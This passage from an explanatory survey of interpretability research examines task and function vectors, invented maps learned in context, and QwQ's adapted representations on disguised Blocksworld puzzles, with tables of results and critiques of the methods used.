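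### Combining two tasks

Todd and colleagues also tested whether function vectors have parts that can be recombined. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first item (Italy), another is to give its capital (Rome), and a third is to copy the last item (France). If the vectors contain one part for which item to pick and another for what to do with it, then simple arithmetic should give a vector for a fourth task, the capital of the last item (Paris):

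last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

They built eight vectors like this and compared them with vectors taken directly from examples of the combined task. This time they counted all lists, including those GPT-J gets wrong when given examples.

| What GPT-J must give for the last item | Ten examples | Vector from examples | Vector from arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 32% | 15% | 60% |
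| Capitalised first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Company that makes the product | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Word with a capital letter | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Opposite | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| French translation | 45% | 16% | 6% |

In three tasks, the vector built by arithmetic worked better than ten examples in the prompt, so some task representations seem to have separable parts. But such vectors mostly failed on past tenses and plurals, although GPT-J does both well from examples. A vector for "past tense of the first item" may not split neatly into "past tense" and "first item", or the original vectors may have been poor, since vectors taken directly from examples did no better.

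### Whether instructions produce the same vector

People usually tell a model what to do instead of showing it examples. The instruction "Map a country to its capital city" and a list of countries with their capitals specify the same task, so a model that represents the task itself might form the same vector for both. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 50 of Todd and colleagues' tasks.

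Step 2 was difficult because an instruction has no answers to shuffle. Davidson and colleagues replaced the instruction with text of similar probability that didn't describe the task: random sequences of tokens, passages of ordinary prose, or instructions for other tasks. They kept the rest of the procedure the same. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts with neither examples nor instructions.

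They then compared the 20 highest-scoring heads for examples with the 20 highest-scoring for instructions. The two sets shared seven heads in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B, with the same counts in the base and post-trained versions. Most of the heads differed, but the overlap was larger than chance would predict, since these models have hundreds of heads and two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average.

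In most models, adding both vectors worked better than adding either one alone, which suggests that each contains something the other lacks. But adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some cases, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger push in the same direction.

Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors by taking the heads selected for one kind of prompt and averaging their outputs on the other kind. Instruction heads with outputs from example prompts usually worked better than the reverse. This suggests that the heads that matter for instructions play at least a minor part in learning from examples, and that the heads that matter most for examples contribute less to following instructions.

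Instruction vectors worked much better in post-trained models than in base models. When the researchers added the instruction vector from the post-trained version to the base model, accuracy rose substantially in three base models, but the two Llama 3.2 base models didn't benefit. The three that improved could evidently use the representation, even though they didn't form an equally effective one from the instruction themselves.

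Davidson and colleagues note that their method may have missed a common representation. For example, one spread thinly over many heads might not show up among the top 20.

### The same task in another format

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a similar split between kinds of examples. They presented seven relations, including opposites, categories and causes, as open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions. They tested two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters.

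Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended examples and the other from multiple-choice questions. Hendel and colleagues had found that their vectors for a task stayed close together when they varied the examples but kept the format the same. A function vector seems to represent both the operation and the form of the answer.

Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads that represent the relation regardless of format. For each head, they compared its outputs for every pair of prompts and checked whether prompts with the same relation had more similar outputs. They summed the outputs of the best heads and called the result a concept vector. The five best heads by this measure never included any of the five that contributed most to the right answer, and the top 20 by each measure had at most four heads in common.

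To compare the two vectors, the researchers gave the models prompts that mixed opposites with French translations. When the last word was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. A function vector from open-ended English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The function vector from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the answers to those questions began with one. The concept vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points when it came from open-ended English examples and by 35 points when it came from multiple-choice questions.

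This was a favourable example, and concept vectors usually had smaller effects than function vectors from the matching format. They had almost no effect when the prompt had no examples. The most abstract record of the task can therefore be decoded from heads that contribute little to the answer. Adding this record can change the output, but that doesn't show that the model relies on it in ordinary runs.

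### Tasks that one vector does not capture

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed only if it raises accuracy above the level without examples and close to the level with them. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes simple tasks whose task vectors fail this test. It suggests that a task vector acts like a single example blended from the examples in the prompt, and that some rules can't be learned from one example.

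The argument uses a simplified transformer that estimates a rule as a matrix W and applies it to the query. From a single example, x → y, the estimate is proportional to y xᵀ. This matrix turns every vector into a multiple of y, so all its outputs lie on one line. In a two-way task, W must turn x into y and y back into x. Both are outputs of W, so they lie on the same line and y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice multiplies x by c² and must return x, so c is 1 or −1. A single vector should therefore work for a two-way task only if y is x or −x.

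Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama-7B with prompts such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the model has to switch the case of each letter.

| Task | One way, examples | One way, vector | Both ways, examples | Both ways, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and capital letters | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| English and Italian | 84% | 78% | 70% | 47% |
| "go" and "going" | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
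| Singular and plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |

The letter task gives the clearest result, because the model makes no mistakes with examples. With the vector, it usually finds the right letter but can't tell which case to use. In the other tasks, the model does worse on the two-way version even with examples, so some of the drop has another cause.

Copying and opposites were exceptions, which would follow from the argument if a word's vector is roughly the negative of its opposite's. On opposites, the vector reached 73%, compared with 83% for examples. But "give the opposite" is also a familiar operation that works the same way in both directions, which could explain the result even if the word vectors are not negatives of each other.

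Using several vectors helped only a little. In Llama-13B, with four examples in the prompt, accuracy on two-way tasks was 67.2% without a vector, 70.4% with one, and 72.5% with a separate vector at every arrow.

Xiong and colleagues found another reason why one added vector can fall short. Each attention head's weights sum to 1, so any examples in the prompt take some of the weight away from the query and change the head's output, u:

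u = w u′ + b

Here u′ is what the head would output if it did not attend to the examples, w is the share of attention that stays on the other tokens, and b is what the examples contribute. Suppose w is 0.6 and b is 2. If u′ is 10 for one query and 20 for another, the outputs are 8 and 14. The examples lower the first output by 2 and the second by 6, so adding the same number to u′ for both queries can't reproduce their effect.

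The equation is exact for each prompt. Xiong and colleagues averaged w and b over prompts for the same task and applied the resulting "task operator" to new queries without examples. They tested it on Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, and it did best overall. Task vectors still recovered much of the benefit of examples on word tasks and on converting text to capitals, but fixed vectors failed when the output required several steps of reasoning about the input.

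The 2023 results hold for simple tasks in models from 2024 and 2025, but they don't extend to the multi-step problems people now often give models. These experiments also don't show whether the much larger models of 2026 form similar vectors.

### Vectors that work but cannot be read

Hendel and colleagues could sometimes read a task from its vector. Using the logit lens, they found "English" among the top words for French-to-English translation, and "capital" and "cities" for the capital-cities task, although none of these words were in the prompts. Todd and colleagues' vector for English-to-French translation produced only meaningless fragments, yet it enabled GPT-J to translate 44.7% of test words without examples. So failing to read a task from a vector is poor evidence that the vector doesn't carry it.

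Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, made a larger comparison of 12 tasks in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, a function vector led the model to the right answer although the logit lens could hardly find that answer in any layer of the unsteered model. In three combinations, the logit lens could read the answer but the vector failed. Nadaf then trained small neural networks to read the answer, with a control task like Hewitt and Liang's, and the networks succeeded in five of the ten cases.

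The result is weaker evidence about tasks than the title suggests. The tools searched for the answer ("Lima"), not the task ("name the capital"), and the prompts already stated the task, as in "The capital of Peru is". The scoring may also explain part of the gap between steering and the logit lens. For capital cities in the base Llama 3.1 8B, steering was 88% accurate, but the lens found the answer in at most 7.8% of cases, even with the vector added. After the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's prediction for the next token. The steering score accepted a correct answer anywhere in the next five tokens, so the model may often have written something else before the capital.

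### What a task vector is evidence for

A task vector meets the test for use, because swapping one vector for another changes which operation the model performs, even when the examples in the prompt show a different one. It comes close to flexible use when it works in an ordinary sentence or as part of a new combination, but in most tests the model only repeats the operation the vector came from.

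The vector also leaves out most of the question. Hendel and colleagues extracted theirs using a dummy query so that it would contain nothing about the real query. For "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", the vector can supply "give the opposite", but "big" has to come from the prompt. For a word problem, an equivalent vector would encode that the answer is a total, but not which quantities to add.

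## An invented map that is encoded but rarely used

Once a model has worked out that a task involves opposites, plurals or capital cities, it can draw on facts it learned in training. Other questions depend on facts that only the prompt contains, such as the layout of a building that a user has just described. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied an extreme case in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, in which ordinary words stand for places on an invented map.

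The researchers put 16 words, including "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on the points of a 4-by-4 grid. A program then took a random walk, moving one point up, down, left or right at each step, and listed the words it passed. Llama 3.1 8B was given this list without any explanation and had to predict the next word. Any neighbour of the current word could come next, so accuracy here means the total probability the model gives to the neighbours.

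For each of the 16 words, Park and colleagues averaged the hidden states from its appearances among the latest 50 words. They then plotted the averages along the two directions in which they differed most. In a late layer, once the walk was long enough, the plot looked like the grid, with neighbouring words close together. Words arranged in a ring formed a ring in the plot. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as one would expect of two fruits, but almost opposite each other in a late layer, matching their positions in the invented ring.

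The invented map doesn't always displace the words' familiar meanings. When the days of the week were arranged in a scrambled ring, the two main directions in the model's representations still showed the usual order of the days, and the scrambled ring appeared only in the third and fourth. Even so, with enough context, the model predicted the neighbours on the scrambled ring well.

Park and colleagues cite similar experiments in which people saw random walks over maps made of pictures. Brain scans showed that a structured representation of the map had formed in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex, regions involved in memory and navigation.

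### Two measures of the match

Dirichlet energy measures how far apart neighbours are in the hidden states. The normalised version adds up the squared distances between the hidden states of neighbouring words and divides the total by the same sum over all pairs of words:

normalised energy = Σ over neighbours ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ over all pairs ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Suppose a map has three points on a line, A–B–C, and each hidden state is a single number. If A, B and C have the values 0, 1 and 2, the squared distances are 1 for A and B, 1 for B and C, and 4 for A and C. Only the first two pairs are neighbours, so the normalised energy is their total divided by the total for all pairs, or 2/6. If the values are 0, 2 and 1, the neighbours' squared distances are 4 and 1, and the energy is 5/6. A lower energy means the hidden states match the map better. Without the division, a model could reach zero by giving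 every word the same hidden state.

Distance correlation includes pairs of words that are not neighbours. It is the correlation between distances in the hidden states and distances in steps on the map. With the values 0, 1 and 2, the hidden distances are 1, 1 and 2, as on the map, so the correlation is 1. With the values 0, 2 and 1, it is −0.5.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first reorganises its hidden states to fit the map and that this allows it to predict the next word. The timing fits that account but does not show that the reorganisation caused the rise in accuracy.

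### A map or a by-product of copying

In March 2026, Arditi proposed a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. Consecutive words are always neighbours on the map, so a model can continue the walk with induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. These heads depend on previous-token heads, which add information about the preceding word to each word's hidden state.

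Park and colleagues considered copying and rejected it. Their baseline counts a prediction as correct once the current word has appeared before. The probability of this is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ for n words and a context of length l, so for a ring of 50 words it is 64% after 50 words. The model's accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster, which matched neither this curve nor a second one that required two earlier appearances. This rules out perfect copying after one or two appearances, but not copying that becomes more reliable with repetition, which could produce a different curve.

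Arditi switched off attention heads in the same model. Accuracy fell from about 90% to 40% without the 32 strongest induction heads and to 30% without the 32 strongest previous-token heads, but only to about 85% without 32 random heads. Switching off the induction heads left the grid visible in the hidden states, but switching off the previous-token heads broke it up.

The three-point line shows how previous-token heads could produce a map by accident. Let A, B and C start with the unrelated vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). They are all equally far apart, so the normalised energy is 4/6. Over a long walk, each word follows each of its neighbours about equally often, so previous-token heads add the average of its neighbours to its average hidden state. This turns A into (1, 1, 0), C into (0, 1, 1), and B into (0.5, 1, 0.5), which is exactly halfway between them. The energy is now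 2/6, the same as for points at 0, 1 and 2. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors and obtained a clear 4-by-4 grid. This mechanism doesn't explain why the grid becomes visible only after the model has read many words, since previous-token heads are active from the start.

Even if the map is a by-product, it may still be useful to the model. In another replication from March 2026, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Jack Ransome removed the three directions that contained most of the map. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions had no effect. That control is weak because three random directions out of 4,096 contain very little information. The map's directions also help to distinguish the words, so removing them could interfere with copying.

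In *Belief or Circuitry?* (May 2026), Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues took the last token's hidden state from a walk on a grid and patched it into a walk on a ring that ended at the same word. In late layers, this shifted the model's preference almost entirely to the grid's neighbours. But the hidden state in those layers may already contain the predicted word, so the patch could have transferred a copied answer instead of a map. Steering with the average difference between grid and ring walks moved the preference about 45% of the way, while control vectors had almost no effect. They conclude that copying and a representation of the map operate in parallel. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence so far, with copying accounting for most of the model's predictions.

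### The same walk in a message and in a reply

Continuing a walk is the easiest use of a map, because the prompt usually already contains the right answers. In February 2026, Lepori and colleagues asked whether models can use the map in other ways. They tested three Gemma 3 models (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 13B on grids and lines of 16 and 25 points. For lines, the models read random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk.

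In the first experiment, the walk was either in the model's own reply, as if the model had been writing it, or in the user's message, with an instruction to give the next word. The models reliably gave a valid next word when the walk was in their own reply, but did much worse when it was in the user's message. Yet both measures showed that they had encoded the map about equally well in the two cases, and slightly better when the walk was in the user's message. Even with a walk of 1,500 words, they still did worse at giving the next word when the walk was in the user's message.

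Copying may explain this gap. When the model continues its own reply, the current token is the last word of the walk, so an induction head can find earlier occurrences of it. After a user's message, several other tokens come between the walk and the answer, so the model first has to retrieve the last word and then find a neighbour for it. The errors could therefore come from losing track of where the walk stopped. Asking the models to repeat the last word of the walk would help to check this.

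### Applying a rule to the map

The second experiment adds a rule. After the walk, the model sees examples in which one word leads to another, such as the word two steps further down, and must apply the same rule to a new word. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, reuse this task, and one of their prompts shows what it involves. The walk and the examples in that prompt fit this grid:

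| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| peach | citrus | apple | strawberry |
| lemon | lime | cherry | fig |
| pear | berry | cucumber | banana |
| prune | plum | tomato | (not visited) |

The six examples include "lime" to "fig" and "lemon" to "cherry", so the rule is two steps to the right. The model must apply this rule to "pear", and the answer is "cucumber". The walk never goes directly between "pear" and "berry", so the model can't find the answer by following two steps it has seen. It has to infer the position of "pear" from the rest of the grid.

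Lepori and colleagues tested one-step and two-step rules on all their maps. On the 5-by-5 grid, they also tested a rule that combines two steps down with one to the side. Every open model did poorly. For one-step rules, guessing at random among the neighbours seen in the walk would be right 53.3% of the time on the 16-point line, 52.1% on the 25-point line, 33.3% on the 4-by-4 grid and 31.2% on the 5-by-5 grid. Models reached about 40% accuracy on the 4-by-4 grid for both one-step and two-step rules.

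For the two-step rule, too, that 40% is not far above a simple guess, although Lepori and colleagues treat it as a sign of some ability. A 4-by-4 grid has eight pairs of words two steps apart in the right direction, and these pairs use each of the 16 words once. The six examples use 12 of those words and the question uses another, leaving three. A solver that guessed among those three without using the map would be right a third of the time. In the fruit example, the three are "cucumber", "plum" and the word that the walk never reached.

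When the prompt made the map easier to use by giving the coordinates of every word, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4-by-4 grid. The models could therefore learn such a rule from examples, but they may have done so by simply adding 2 to a coordinate, so this isn't evidence that they could recognise the rule without numbers.

### Reasoning models from 2025

Lepori and colleagues also gave the rule task to four closed reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The walks were 1,500 words long, enough for nearly every pair of neighbours on a small grid to occur many times, so a solver with scratch paper could reconstruct the map.

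On lines, some of these models did clearly better than the open ones with one-step and two-step rules. On grids, their accuracy collapsed. The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes when the prompt gave the coordinates, so the rule was not the obstacle. Lepori and colleagues then asked these two models to describe the structure behind a walk. Both usually mentioned a grid of the right size, but this test was lenient because they didn't have to place any words on the grid. Accuracy on the rule task improved, but not to 100%, when the prompt revealed the grid's size and explained that the examples linked positions on it.

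Chain-of-thought reasoning didn't consistently help. Gemini 2.5 Pro often did worse when the researchers limited its reasoning to 128 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with no reasoning at all. All the models except Flash did well on the simpler task of naming a valid next word, especially on grids.

The researchers couldn't examine these models' hidden states, so the failures don't show whether the models had encoded a map without using it. The models also date from 2025, so their scores don't show what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

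### Whether the map is inert

Lepori and colleagues describe the maps in the open models as largely inert, or decodable but unused, because the maps are present but the models' answers are wrong. They did not remove or change the maps to see whether the answers would change. A model could give the same wrong answers if it used its map badly or combined it with a poor guess at the rule.

They also observe that the same words matched the map less well in the rule examples than in the walk, which suggests that the models didn't carry the map over to the examples, where they needed it. But the match would be weaker there anyway if the map comes from mixing in the preceding word, because that word is always a neighbour in the walk, while in the examples it is a label such as "Input:" or a word two steps away. The models could also still use the walk's hidden states directly when processing later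 tokens.

The models might also encode the map in a form that neither measure detects. This would change the explanation of their failures more than the conclusion about whether they use the map, since their low accuracy shows that they didn't use it well in any form.

A more serious worry is that the task is so artificial, with nothing in the prompt to show that the examples relate to the walk. Lepori and colleagues checked this by putting three solved problems before the question, all on the same 5-by-5 grid with the same words in the same places, and accuracy remained poor.

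Matsutani and colleagues changed this design in September 2026 and got a different result. Before the question, they gave the models up to 32 solved problems, each with its own walk and a new assignment of words. The models could not reuse an earlier map, but they could learn how the examples relate to the walk. On two-step rules, the base versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters became more accurate on all five types of grid, and their accuracy levelled off as the number of solved problems grew. Llama 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 models also improved. Solved problems helped even when their maps had a different shape from the one in the question.

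Solved problems in the prompt moved the map to different directions in the hidden states, so probes trained on prompts with solved problems failed on prompts without them. The improvement did not come from a better map, since a probe for which words are neighbours did equally well with any number of solved problems, and the energy of the walk stayed about the same. The rule examples, where Lepori and colleagues had found the map weak, also came to match it more closely.

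Matsutani and colleagues then ran the missing intervention. For 20 rounds, they trained a probe and erased the directions it used. As a control, they erased the same amount in unrelated directions. Erasing the map reduced the probability of the right answer more than the control did, and the gap was larger when the prompt contained solved problems. So whether the map is inert depends on the prompt, which Lepori and colleagues' definition allows.

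The rise in accuracy exaggerates the change, because solved problems can also teach the model that the answer is always a word the examples haven't used yet. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of elimination contributes to the improvement, and they describe the models' use of the map as still partial. Their erasure results are better evidence of use than the accuracy scores. However, the control directions were unrelated to the task, so they don't rule out that erasing other information needed for the task would do similar damage.

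## A planning puzzle with its words replaced

On the invented maps, the model had to infer the new meanings of words like "apple" from a list of neighbours. Disguised Blocksworld also gives familiar words new meanings, but its prompt states all the rules, and a reasoning model can write thousands of words before answering. Researchers can therefore follow a word's hidden states while the model works out what the word means.

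Blocksworld is an old test problem in automated planning. Blocks stand on a table or on one another, and a hand can hold one block at a time and take only a block with nothing on top of it. The four actions are picking a block up from the table, putting it down, stacking it on another block and unstacking it. Suppose C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with C at the bottom, A in the middle and B on top. The solution is to unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A, stack A on C, pick up B, and stack B on A.

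In the disguised version, called Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". The words for facts change too, so "C is on A" becomes "C craves A". A model can attack a block only if "province" and "planet" are true of the block and "harmony" is true. These mean that the block is clear, the block is on the table and the hand is empty. The solution above now begins "feast C from A, succumb C, attack A".

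Ordinary text often describes stacking things and picking them up, so a model may solve the plain version partly from familiar associations, such as taking the top object off first. In the disguised version, no familiar association would lead a model to choose "succumb" after "feast". Every solution to one version still translates step by step into a solution to the other, and a conventional planning program, which ignores what the words mean, does equally well on both. If a model does worse on the disguised version, the extra difficulty must come from the description.

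The replaced words may not be the only difference between the two versions, though. In the prompts from *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026), the plain version explains the rules in everyday sentences, while the disguised one lists the conditions and effects of each action. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* by renaming the facts step by step and keeping everything else fixed. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with everything renamed. The model never refused to answer, but it produced more malformed actions and more actions that the rules didn't allow.

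### Scores from 2024 to 2026

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) reported that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of 600 plain puzzles with three to five blocks, and that none solved as many as 5% of the disguised ones. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised puzzles even when given the key for translating the words back. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the plain puzzles, 52.8% of the disguised ones and 37.3% of a version that used random strings.

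Newer models have narrowed the gap. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, updated 2026) used much harder tasks, including puzzles with hundreds of blocks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45 Blocksworld tasks with normal names and 31 with random strings. Across eight kinds of planning problem, it solved 245 of 360 tasks with normal names and 231 with random strings. GPT-5, from 2025, had a larger drop, from 205 to 152.

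Kharlapenko and colleagues studied QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from March 2025. Its scores no longer reflect what current models can do, but researchers can examine and change its hidden states, which they can't do with Gemini.

### Fifteen sets of replacement words

The experiment used 300 four-block puzzles. QwQ solved 96% of them in the plain version and 35% with the original replacement words, where it wrote about 16,000 tokens per puzzle on average. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 92% to 18%. To test whether the choice of words matters, Kharlapenko and colleagues made 14 more sets of replacement words for the main experiments and later added five. The table gives QwQ's accuracy on some of these sets. Its first row differs slightly from the 35% above.

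| Pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast (original) | 33% |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |

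Excluding the random strings in the last row, accuracy in the 15 main sets ranged from 5% to 48%. Kharlapenko and colleagues think the words' usual meanings interfere more with QwQ's use of the new ones when the usual meanings fit together, as those of gardening words do. The set in which "release" means pick up and "grasp" means put down supports this, since the usual meanings there are nearly the reverse of the new ones. But cooking words also fit together, and QwQ did about as well with them as with made-up words that have no usual meaning. Interference from usual meanings is probably part of the difficulty but can't be all of it.

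When the puzzle's words were replaced with random strings, QwQ reasoned for only about 2,000 tokens and explicitly identified the puzzle as Blocksworld. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that some version of the disguised puzzle was in its training data, and they left this set out of their analysis of hidden states. Recognition alone doesn't prove this, because a model can also recognise the puzzle from its structure. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified Blocksworld even when the random strings were newly generated. It didn't recognise four of the other kinds of problem, but it solved only seven fewer tasks in total across those four when they were disguised, so a model can succeed without recognising the problem.

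A leak could also matter for the original words, which had been public for years. Kharlapenko and colleagues didn't see QwQ recognise Blocksworld in its reasoning on that set, but the reasoning text may not include everything that influences the model.

### A vector for an action, whatever its name

To track what "attack" comes to mean, Kharlapenko and colleagues took QwQ's reasoning on a batch of puzzles up to a chosen point, such as 7,000 tokens. They averaged the hidden states for every recent mention of "attack", including the token just before each mention. They repeated this every 200 tokens, for every layer and every action and fact.

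Such an average still contains a lot that is unrelated to the action's role. The researchers therefore centred each vector by subtracting the mean of all the actions in the same word set, then averaged each action's centred vectors across the word sets.

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers and there are only two actions. In one word set, "attack" (pick up) has the vector (8, 1) and "succumb" (put down) has (6, −1). Subtracting their mean, (7, 0), gives the centred vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1). In another set, "illuminate" (pick up) has (−3, 1) and "silence" (put down) has (−3, −1). Subtracting their mean, (−3, 0), gives (0, 1) and (0, −1). The original vectors for "attack" and "illuminate" point in nearly opposite directions, but the centred ones point in similar directions. The average of these two centred vectors, (0.5, 1), represents picking up, whichever word is used for it.

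In QwQ, the similarity between the centred vectors for equivalent actions rose during the reasoning and levelled off at about 7,000 tokens, typically when the model stops examining single actions and starts building sequences of them. From about layers 20 to 30, the vectors clustered by action rather than by word set. The vectors for actions in plain Blocksworld were at first unrelated to those from the disguised puzzles, but they also grew much more similar to them during the reasoning. So even the words "pick up" seem to acquire a meaning specific to the puzzle.

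Kharlapenko and colleagues also stress that different actions became less and less similar, which they interpret as the model actively telling them apart. Much of the drop in similarity follows from the arithmetic, because the centred vectors in a word set always add up to zero. If each vector moves closer to the average for its own action, it has to move away from the averages for the others.

Convergence by itself also doesn't show that the model understands the actions. "Attack" and "illuminate" occur in similar places in a plan, next to similar words, so their vectors could converge as a by-product of attention, as may have happened with the invented maps.

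### Adding late vectors early

The main intervention adds vectors from late in the model's reasoning to its hidden states earlier on. Kharlapenko and colleagues collected these vectors 7,000 tokens into QwQ's reasoning on 40 puzzles it had solved. In its reasoning on 100 other puzzles, they then changed the hidden state at every mention of an action or fact between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. They added two-thirds of the old state to one-third of the late vector, then scaled the result to the old state's length. For example, mixing (3, 0) with (0, 3) gives (2, 1), which they would lengthen from about 2.2 to 3. QwQ then continued reasoning with the changed states.

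The headline accuracy of "up to 43%" is for the original word set, using whichever of four layers worked best. QwQ solved 33% on that word set without the change. The averaged vectors did slightly better on it, with a gain of 11 points. Over all 14 word sets, the gains at any one layer were much smaller. The table gives them in percentage points, with standard errors.

| Layer | Vectors from the same word set | Vectors averaged over word sets |
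|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.57 ± 0.84 | 1.79 ± 0.97 |
| 30 | 0.64 ± 1.29 | 1.36 ± 1.20 |
| 40 | 0.57 ± 0.92 | 1.43 ± 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.36 ± 1.01 | 0.93 ± 0.61 |

A gain of 1.4 to 1.8 points is one or two more puzzles in a hundred. Three of the eight results are significant at the usual 5% level (both at layer 20 and the averaged vectors at layer 40). But the tests were one-tailed, so they counted only improvements. With two-tailed tests, only the layer 40 result would be significant, and it wouldn't be after a standard correction for running eight tests. The researchers also chose the mixing proportion by trying several at layer 20, which may favour the results there.

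Random vectors of the same length, used as a control, lowered accuracy by 0.36 points at layer 20 (standard error 1.08) but raised it in layers up to about 10. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that noise there disrupts the misleading usual meanings of the words. They also tried shuffled vectors, for example giving "attack" the late vector for "overcome". These lowered accuracy in the middle layers, as expected if the vectors' content matters, but from layer 30 on they helped about as much as the correct vectors from the same word set. This was an exploratory run on fewer word sets, and the effects in late layers varied a lot. Still, a gain in the late layers can't count as evidence that the model used the right meaning for each action. The researchers report no shuffled version of the averaged vectors, which gave the best result at layer 40.

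### Replacing and removing the vectors

In a second test, Kharlapenko and colleagues replaced the hidden states at every mention of an action or fact between tokens 2,000 and 4,000. They substituted a vector built from the averages over word sets, in all layers up to a chosen one. QwQ consistently did better with the correct vectors than with shuffled ones, so it could use a representation that had lost most of what was specific to the word "attack".

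However, QwQ also kept reasonable accuracy when the researchers replaced all the actions with the same vector. It could presumably still tell which action was which from the prompt, its earlier reasoning or other nearby tokens. The useful evidence is therefore the difference in accuracy between correct and shuffled vectors, since accuracy after replacement shows little by itself. The averages also included the word set being tested. Leaving that set out would have been a stricter test of whether a meaning carries over from one set of names to another.

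The third test subtracted each word set's own late vectors, again between tokens 2,000 and 4,000. This lowered the score by 2.3 points (± 0.99) more than subtracting shuffled vectors did when applied to layers 10 to 20, and by 2.9 points (± 1.06) more when extended to layer 30. These are the study's most convincing results, because the two conditions disturb the model in similar ways and differ mainly in whether each vector is matched to the right action.

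The tests make it likely that QwQ uses the adapted vectors to some extent, but they don't show that the adaptation explains much of its success. The gain of under two points is much smaller than the gap between 96% on the plain puzzles and an average of about 25% on the 14 disguises. But the interventions covered only 1,000 or 2,000 tokens of reasoning that often ran to more than 15,000, and QwQ would have adapted its vectors by token 7,000 anyway. Such a brief head start would be expected to have a small effect even if the adaptation were essential.

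### A base model reading the same text

This adaptation is not unique to reasoning models. Kharlapenko and colleagues gave QwQ's reasoning text to Qwen2.5-32B, the base model from which QwQ was trained, and extracted vectors in the same way. The base model's vectors converged almost as well, only a little more slowly, even though it solves none of the disguised puzzles on its own.

Convergence doesn't guarantee success in reasoning models either. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, another reasoning model of the same size, showed similar convergence but solved only 8% of the disguised puzzles.

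Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that language models in general adapt their representations to the context, and that reasoning models differ in producing a context long enough to use the adaptation. The first claim fits their results and those on invented maps, but they have less evidence for the second. When they added late vectors to the base model as it continued QwQ's reasoning, accuracy didn't noticeably improve, because the base model broke down on such long texts. So the base model may form the vectors but be unable to use them, or it might be able to use them if it could sustain a long argument.

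A parallel comes from work on backtracking, in which a reasoning model abandons a line of thought and tries another. A summary on the website of MATS, a research training programme, describes a direction in the hidden states that already exists in the base model, before it is trained for reasoning. Adding this direction to the base model's hidden states doesn't make it backtrack, which suggests that the training gave an existing representation a new use.

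### Whether the text or the extra computation makes the difference

A chain of thought gives a model both more information to read and more tokens to compute on. *Reasoning as State Transition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects. The researchers used probes to detect the correct answer to a problem rather than the meaning of a word, mainly in seven related models with 7 billion parameters. The problems included logic puzzles and competition mathematics.

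Training for reasoning made little difference to probe accuracy before the models started writing. On the hardest true-or-false logic puzzles, it raised the accuracy of the written answers by up to 30 points but initial probe accuracy by only 2. On difficult problems, probe accuracy rose as the models wrote and ended higher in the strong reasoning models. On an easier set of logic problems, where the probes were nearly perfect from the start, probe accuracy tended to fall as the models wrote.

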